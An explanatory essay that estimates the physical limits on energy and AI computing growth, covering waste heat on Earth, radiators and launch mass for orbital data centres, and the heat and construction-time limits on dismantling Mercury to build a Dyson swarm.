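Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion all release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it counts as extra heat. With fossil fuels, the greenhouse effect becomes a problem long before the heat from burning them does. Within a couple of months, the carbon dioxide from burning coal traps more heat than the fire gave off.

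Solar power is different, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) treats renewable energy as adding no heat at all. That is too generous to solar panels, which are darker than most ground. For each unit of electricity, a panel adds

(share of light the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) / panel efficiency

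units of heat. The solar figures below assume a panel that reflects 10% of the light and turns 25% into electricity.

| Source | Heat added per unit of electricity |
|---|---|
| Nuclear, fusion or coal plant | 2 to 3 |
| Solar panels on bright desert (reflects 35%) | 1.0 |
| Solar panels on grassland (reflects 20%) | 0.4 |
| Solar panels on dark forest or sea (reflects 10% or less) | None |

Balbi and Lingam also calculate the effect of solar panels, but they use Earth's overall reflectivity of 30%. Most of that comes from clouds, which panels on the ground don't cover, so their method overestimates how much sunlight the ground reflects.

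Solar panels on grassland add about a seventh as much heat as a typical nuclear plant for the same electricity, so electricity output could double nearly three more times before adding as much heat. But panels that supplied 2,000 TW, a hundred times today's energy use, would already cover about a quarter of Earth's land, leaving room for less than two more doublings.

People could also offset the heat by reflecting sunlight, for example with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. Offsetting 4 watts per square meter would require reflecting a little over 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That might make a hundredfold rise in energy use tolerable, though each further doubling would require twice as much reflection.

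### Fifty years of estimates

Researchers have agreed fairly closely on how much a given level of energy use would warm the planet, but not on when it would happen. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search*, cite a 1975 calculation that 2,100 TW would cause about 1 °C of warming, which is close to the first row of the table. That calculation put the date at around 2050, because western energy use was then growing by 7% a year. World energy use has grown by about 2% a year. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) gives a later date, with waste heat causing about 3 °C of warming within a few hundred years.

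Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, give the most dramatic date. They apply the 15% annual growth of AI's electricity demand to all human energy use and find that Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in about 67 years. Their calculation starts from 255 K, Earth's temperature as seen from space. Starting from the surface temperature of 288 K would bring the date forward by about one doubling time, or five years. The arithmetic is otherwise sound, but it would take decades for AI to use enough power to set the growth rate of the whole energy system. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that wants to put data centres in orbit.

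Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that heat will be the main bottleneck for AI "in the coming decades", ahead of data and capital. They correctly separate solar and wind power from fossil fuels and fission. But their argument depends on an absolute limit to how much heat Earth can shed, and they neither quantify that limit nor use a climate model. They also write that Earth already sheds heat at close to its maximum rate, but the Stefan–Boltzmann law sets no such maximum, since a warmer planet radiates more.

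By a rough calculation, their claim would require AI's power use to grow about 67,000-fold, or 16 doublings. The 30 GW of AI data centres at the end of 2025 came to 0.00006 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, and AI alone would have to reach 4 watts. That would take 16 years at one doubling a year, but about 80 years at the 15% a year that Nachtrieb and Smith use. Heat could limit AI within a few decades, but only if AI's power use doubles every year or two for the whole period. Power plants, chips and land would all limit growth first.

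### Plans to compute in orbit

Zhu and Zhu suggest moving data centres off the planet. Several companies plan to do so for other reasons, and SpaceX's plan is the largest. In October 2025 Elon Musk calculated that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kW of computing per ton, would add 100 GW of AI capacity annually. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes this calculation and his estimate that space would be the cheapest place to run AI "within 2 to 3 years".

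SpaceX showed AI1, its first design for a data-centre satellite, in June 2026. The satellite is 70 metres across and has 150 kilowatts of computing power and a liquid-cooled radiator (The News International, *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers*, 2026). On 25 November the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites (Digital Journal, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). A week later, *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reported that Nvidia had designed a computer for them. The first satellite could be working in 2027, according to *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026).

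Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 satellites, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), which also lists a Chinese project by the company Adaspace. Google plans to launch only two prototypes by early 2027, with the satellite company Planet.

These plans would do little about the heat limit on Earth. The favoured orbit is low and follows the line between day and night, where satellites are almost always in sunlight. About a quarter of the heat from a panel 650 km up would still reach Earth. The panel has to absorb about 3.6 watts of sunlight for each watt of electricity, so Earth would receive nearly one watt of heat that would otherwise have missed it. Solar panels in a bright desert add about as much heat per watt of electricity. Much higher orbits or collectors around the Sun would avoid this.

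Heat doesn't limit computing at the scale of present plans. The heat limit on Earth is around 2,000 TW, while Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google think the orbit along the day–night line has room for terawatts of computing (*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, 2025). Companies want to go to orbit for the sunlight and to avoid waiting for land and grid connections. A solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground, according to Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*.

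### How large the radiators must be

People often assume that cooling is easy in space because space is cold. But a vacuum carries no heat away by contact, so a satellite has to radiate all of it. At 300 K (27 °C), a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates

0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ = 413 watts per square metre

A flat panel radiates from both sides, so it sheds about 830 watts per square metre. A gigawatt data centre would need 1.2 square kilometres of panel.

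Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so hotter radiators can be much smaller:

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed, W/m² of two-sided panel | Panel area for 1 GW, km² |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 830 | 1.2 |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1,530 | 0.65 |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 2,610 | 0.38 |

The chips limit how hot a radiator can run, because heat flows only from hot to cold and a chip therefore has to be hotter than its radiator. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, points out that 350 K is already hot for a radiator, because each step between the radiator and the chip makes the chip some degrees hotter, and hot processors work less efficiently and fail sooner.

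The areas in the table also don't account for heat that the radiator absorbs. A white panel facing the Sun might absorb 20% of the sunlight, or about 270 watts per square metre. At 300 K that would cancel a third of its cooling, and the gigawatt data centre would need 1.8 square kilometres instead of 1.2. Operators can avoid most of this heat by keeping the radiator edge-on to the Sun, but it still receives infrared light from Earth.

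Turyshev's base case, which includes absorbed heat and the satellite's own power use, needs 2,500 square metres of radiator per megawatt of computing. The solar panels for the same megawatt cover 5,640 square metres. Because the radiators are smaller than the panels, any company that can build and launch the panels can probably build and launch the radiators too.

A satellite might not need a separate radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes putting the chips directly behind the solar cells, so the whole panel acts as the radiator. If such a panel absorbs 90% of the sunlight and radiates from both sides, the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives it a temperature of about 58 °C, which chips can tolerate. Google accepts that cooling in orbit still needs engineering work, but physical limits don't rule it out.

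### A million tons a year

Mass is a bigger problem. Musk's calculation allows 10 kg per kilowatt of computing. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kg, including solar panels, radiators, structure, propulsion and shielding. At that weight, a million tons of satellites would provide 17 to 29 GW instead of 100. At the light end of Turyshev's range for existing spacecraft, solar arrays alone weigh about 6 kg per kilowatt, which would leave 4 of Musk's 10 kg for everything else. Integrated panels could save a lot of weight, but nobody has flown them at this scale.

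SpaceX flew about 165 Falcon rockets in 2025. Each can carry roughly 17 tons if the company recovers the booster, so it launched at most about 2,800 tons. A million tons is about 360 times as much, or 8.5 doublings. If Turyshev is right about the weight, 100 GW a year would take 3.4 to 5.9 million tons, or 10 to 11 doublings.

| For 100 GW a year | At Musk's weight | At Turyshev's weight |
|---|---|---|
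| Mass to launch each year | 1 million tons | 3.4–5.9 million tons |
| Starship flights a day, at 200 tons each | 14 | 47–81 |
| Date if tonnage doubles every year from 2025 | 2034 | 2035–36 |
| Date if it grows 2.8-fold a year | 2031 | About 2032 |

The last row uses the growth rate of American fighter production in the Second World War. SpaceX would have to sustain that rate for six or seven years, longer than the war lasted. A scenario with 100 GW a year in orbit by the mid-2030s is therefore feasible if AGI speeds up construction. Heat would not rule out a scenario that reaches this level by 2028, but the required build rate would be too high.

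Launches may be easier to expand than this suggests. Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing to replace Falcon, is meant to be fully reusable, so SpaceX could add flights without building a new rocket for each one. About 100 Starships, each flying once a week, could launch a million tons a year. Building that many is plausible, though they would also need enough launch pads and fuel.

Satellite production starts from a smaller base. SpaceX launched roughly 3,000 Starlink internet satellites in 2025. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the current model has about 28 kilowatts of solar panels, so that year's satellites had about 84 megawatts. Reaching 100 gigawatts a year would take another ten doublings. That would require about 670,000 AI1 satellites a year, or 1,800 a day, and at that rate the million satellites the government has authorised would all be built in 18 months. But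 a million tons of machinery a year is less than 1% of what the world's car factories produce by weight, so converted factories could make the satellites if they could get the parts.

### Whether orbit will be cheaper by 2028

Musk's cost estimate, which has a clearer date than the 100 GW, implies that orbit will be the cheapest place for AI by October 2028 at the latest. Turyshev calculates that satellites weighing 40 kg per kilowatt can compete with data centres on the ground only if building and launching them costs a total of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Launch alone currently costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that much on a Falcon 9. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) also calls the economics unproven.

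Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect launch prices to fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035. Launching a kilowatt of solar power would then cost about $810 for each year it operates, comparable to the $570 to $3,000 a year that American data centres pay for a kilowatt of electricity. They start from $1,800 per kilogram, the price of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy when the company had launched about 400 tons in total, and assume that the price falls by 20% each time that total doubles. Reaching $200 would take about ten doublings, so SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tons, which would take about 180 Starship flights a year for ten years.

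So far, prices have not followed that curve. SpaceX launched several times 400 tons in 2025 alone, which should have roughly halved the price, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues still give $3,600 per kilogram as the current price on a Falcon 9. SpaceX's own costs may have fallen much further, since it has little competition and no need to pass on the savings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that Starship could cost SpaceX less than $60 per kilogram if each part flew ten times. Musk's date depends on reaching that much reuse within two years and then building very cheap satellites.

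Satellite Today's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With 'Project Suncatcher' Moonshot* (2025) quotes Google's more modest conclusion that neither fundamental physics nor "insurmountable economic barriers" rule out the idea. That seems right, but at Turyshev's weights, 180 Starship flights a year would add only about 1 GW of computing annually. American data centres alone are likely to need nearly nine times as much new power each year until 2030.

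Moving to orbit would not ease the shortage of chips either. Adding 100 GW a year would require new computing hardware each year that uses more than three times as much power as all the hardware in the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

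## Taking Mercury apart to surround the Sun with collectors

A hundred gigawatts of new satellites a year is tiny beside the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 19 trillion times as much power as people use. A Dyson swarm, which the physicist Freeman Dyson described in 1960, would capture a large share of that output with a huge number of solar collectors, each in its own orbit around the Sun. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) quotes Dyson's description of a "loose collection or swarm of objects", which differs from the solid shell people often picture. An orbiting mirror only has to hold itself together, while a shell would have to be far stronger than any known material to avoid collapsing.

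According to Epoch AI, anyone who follows AI debates will eventually hear that Dyson swarms could arrive a few years after AI automates AI research. *AI 2027* gives a date of 2035, but for rings of satellites much smaller than a full swarm. The rings contain "trillions of tons" of material, or about a hundred-millionth of Mercury's mass of 330 million trillion tons.

### The 31-year plan

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know how soon humanity could send probes to every reachable galaxy. The launch would take up to six hours of the Sun's output, so they first needed a way to collect it. In their plan, robots dismantle Mercury and surround the Sun with mirrors at about Mercury's distance. The mirrors focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over that sphere, comes to 3.9 kg per square metre, the weight of half a millimetre of iron. They also assume that:

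- the robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface
- a third of the sunlight that collectors catch reaches Mercury as useful power
- a tenth of that power launches material, for example with mass drivers (electromagnetic tracks that fling cargo into space), and the rest goes into refining or is lost
- it takes five years to turn material into a working collector in the right orbit.

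On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

Lifting all of Mercury out of its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in about 80 minutes, but humanity would take nearly 3 billion years to use it at today's rate. The plan therefore depends on each set of collectors powering the launch of the next.

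The feedback is very strong. Launching a kilogram from Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so a collector can launch enough material to replace itself in less than three days, or 130 times over in a year. Power still doubles only every eight months or so, because each new collector takes five years to start working. The equation for growth with a delay, g = k·e^(−gT), shows how much depends on those five years:

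| Delay before a collector works | Doubling time | Time to complete the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 months | 41 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 11 years |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 6 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | 2 years |

The time in the first row is ten years longer than Armstrong and Sandberg's result, which makes little difference to the argument. They write that the details are "not all that important" because exponential growth finishes the job in a few cycles whatever the exact numbers. That is true of the number of cycles, but putting dates on a scenario also requires knowing how long each cycle takes.

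### Forty-four doublings

A simpler calculation starts from the 20 terawatts that people use now. Reaching the Sun's full output would take about 44 doublings. That is 44 years at one doubling a year, less than four years at one a month, and almost 900 years at the world economy's present growth rate.

World energy use has doubled only four or five times since 1850, so a forecast of 44 equal doublings extends a trend far beyond experience. The doubling time could easily change along the way. If the first 22 doublings took a month each and the last 22 took a year each, the total would be about 24 years. A builder that doubles its output every month on Earth might therefore still be decades from a swarm.

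### Heat on Mercury

Near the end of the plan, collectors would send a large share of the Sun's output to Mercury. The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that this would melt the launch equipment. If all the Sun's power turned into heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away.

The table shows how long the job would take if Mercury's surface stayed at a given temperature, assuming launches were efficient enough to release only as much heat as the energy that went into lifting the material. The last column is for collectors that weigh 100 grams per square metre, the same as the plastic solar film in Binder's design. A full swarm of these would use less than 3% of the planet.

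| Surface temperature | What happens at that temperature | Whole planet | Thin collectors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Rock stays solid | 14,000 years | 570 years |
| 2,000 K | Rock and iron melt | 850 years | 36 years |
| 3,000 K | Rock and iron boil | 170 years | 7 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant solid melts | 53 years | 2 years |

These times are optimistic. They would all be nine times as long if nine-tenths of the energy became heat on the planet, as Armstrong and Sandberg's launch assumption roughly implies. So the 31-year schedule can't be met for the whole planet, even with equipment that works at the highest melting point of any known material.

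Heat also prevents steady doubling. At 2,000 K, Mercury reaches its heat limit about halfway through the 44 doublings. After that, material can leave only at a constant rate, so the swarm grows by the same amount each year.

Thinner collectors are the most promising way around this. Armstrong and Sandberg expected a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by stiffer struts, which could weigh much less than their average of 3.9 kg. In a later talk, Armstrong called dismantling a planet the "conservative assumption", because better materials might make it unnecessary.

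Builders could also mine asteroids, which have much more surface for their mass and so shed heat more easily. According to thequantummilkman, the whole asteroid belt weighs 2.4 × 10²¹ kg, enough for a little over half of a thin swarm if all of it were usable. But sunlight there is roughly fifty times weaker than at Mercury, and an unpowered trip inward takes about a year. Another suggestion is to throw rock a few hundred metres up and catch it with passing satellites, which would carry much of the heat away. Nobody has worked out how large the satellites would have to be to survive the catch.

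### Getting collectors into place

Material launched from Mercury starts out orbiting the Sun in the planet's orbital plane at about 47 km a second. Collectors in that plane can form a ring, but a swarm that catches sunlight going in every direction also needs tilted orbits. Tilting an orbit by 30 degrees takes a change in velocity of about 25 km a second, which requires more than thirty times as much energy per kilogram as leaving Mercury.

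Collectors could instead use the pressure of sunlight to make the turn, as solar sails do. This pressure is weak. Even tilted at the best angle, a collector made of half a millimetre of iron would need about 200 years, forty times the delay that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for the whole process. A reflective collector of 100 grams per square metre could make the turn in a little over five years, so thinner collectors help with steering as well as with heat.

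Tilted orbits also cross, so collectors can collide. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes work by the astronomer Brian Lacki and explains that only a limited number of belts fit around a star without crossing, and that collectors in a full swarm move at very different velocities. At 47 km a second, a one-kilogram fragment hits with the energy of about 260 kg of TNT. Debris from one collision could cause others, and *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) warns that large swarms may be infeasible to maintain for very long periods because preventing this requires constant guidance. This is a stronger objection to keeping a full swarm for a million years than to building one. The rings in *AI 2027* largely avoid the problem because satellites in neighbouring rings move in nearly the same direction.

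Iron is also an awkward choice because most of Mercury's iron is in its core, under some 400 km of rock, and the surface contains only about 2%. The first collectors would have to use something else, such as aluminium or magnesium. Mining the core later would involve handling partly molten metal.

### The first factory in space

The 44 doublings start from all the power people use on Earth, but that power isn't available for mining Mercury. Somebody has to build the first factory in space that can make more factories. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, describes what that might take.

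One of its designs begins with a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Robots dig up soil and melt some of it into paving slabs. A chemical plant separates the rest into useful elements, a second section makes parts, and a third assembles them into machines. A roof of solar cells powers the seed, and a central computer controls it. The seed is 120 metres across and uses 1.7 megawatts, according to Freitas and Merkle. It takes a year to set up and then doubles every year.

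That doubling time was an assumption, chosen partly because earlier studies had used similar figures. The power requirement is also uncertain. A second design in the same report, in which each factory builds complete copies of itself, might need gigawatts.

Building with self-copying factories is still far faster. Freitas and Merkle describe an earlier NASA estimate that a factory starting at 100 tons on the Moon would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells if it couldn't copy itself, but less than 20 years if it could.

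The hardest requirement is closure, meaning the factory can make everything it contains. Earlier designs made at most 90–96% of their materials locally. If even 4% of the mass of the satellites in *AI 2027* had to come from Earth, each trillion tons of satellites would require 40 billion tons of imports. Launching that much would take 40,000 years at the million tons a year that Musk hopes for. But a factory that extracted all 84 elements in common industrial use would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because many of them are very rare in lunar soil. The NASA team instead designed the factory to do without exotic elements and aimed for 100% closure.

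Electronics are the least convincing part of the design. It allows seven tons for a chip plant, but a single EUV lithography machine weighs more than 100 tons. A small plant might make chips good enough to point a mirror, but probably not to run advanced AI. The advanced chips could come from Earth, because they are light. At one gram per ton of satellite, a trillion tons of satellites would need a million tons of chips, which is a large but not absurd amount.

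NASA proposed to develop the factory in four phases:

1. A robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy then does the same.
2. The robot also assembles other useful products.
3. It receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make the parts.
4. It receives only natural soil and ore.

The team expected the last two phases to be much harder than the first two. NASA's new leadership chose not to fund the programme, and no system has yet passed the fourth phase, even on Earth.

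Later designs start smaller. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2017), in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, estimate that landing as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years could start a self-sustaining industry. People on Earth would operate the first machines by remote control, and later ones would run themselves. Remote control works on the Moon because a signal arrives in a little over a second, but a signal to Mercury takes 5 to 12 minutes. AGI would remove the need for remote control and could probably shorten the 20 years a lot.

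Small seeds are fragile, though. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* describes a design in which robots can replace some broken modules, but a serious failure of the power controls or the main manufacturing interface would halt the whole colony. Duplicates would fix this but make the seed heavier.

Growing from a single 1.7-megawatt seed to the Sun's full output takes 68 doublings instead of 44. Sending a thousand seeds would reduce that number by ten.

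### How soon a swarm could be ready

A Dyson swarm is physically possible. The Sun supplies enough energy, Mercury has more than enough material, and thin collectors can steer themselves. Heat limits the pace of the work but doesn't prevent it.

Estimates of the construction time vary widely. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* estimates that construction would take much longer than 1,000 years, partly because cathedrals and the Great Wall of China took centuries, and partly because rearranging a planet like Jupiter would use 800 years of the Sun's output. Neither comparison fits well, because finished collectors could help build more collectors, and because taking Mercury apart would use only 80 minutes of the Sun's output. At the other extreme, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes a swarm around Mars by 2090 without assuming AGI. But that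 swarm would supply only as much power as people already use on Earth, and the schedule depended on a large spacecraft landing on Mars in 2024, which didn't happen.

Capturing 1% of the Sun's output within a century of AGI looks feasible. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* calculates that this would take 0.7% of Mercury, even if the collectors were made of foil half a millimetre thick. If launching were efficient, Mercury could radiate away the heat it produced in about ten years at 2,000 K. If industry started from NASA's seed and doubled every year, the remaining work would take about 60 years, leaving some 30 years to develop the seed. Completing the whole swarm within the century would require thin collectors, efficient launching and probably faster doubling.

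Completing the swarm within five years of AGI would require 68 doublings, each in less than four weeks, starting with the first factory of its kind. Nobody has a design for a whole industrial system that grows that fast. Mercury would also overheat long before the swarm was finished unless the collectors were extremely thin.

The satellites in *AI 2027* are a much smaller job, and heat would not be a problem. The scenario's robots begin spreading through the solar system in 2030. If the first factories take a year to set up, four years are left. Growing from a 100-ton seed to a trillion tons takes 33 doublings, or one every six weeks. If rockets had already delivered a million tons of equipment, a full year of launches at Musk's target, reaching a trillion tons would take 20 doublings, or one every ten weeks. If the factories also finished by making a hundred times their own weight in satellites,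 each doubling could take sixteen weeks.

Even a sixteen-week doubling time is a little shorter than the four to eight months Binder calculates for known methods on Earth, where mines, roads and spare parts already exist. The date is too early unless AI quickly develops much faster methods that work in space almost immediately. If the same initial million tons doubled every six months, the first trillion tons would be in orbit between about 2037 and 2041.
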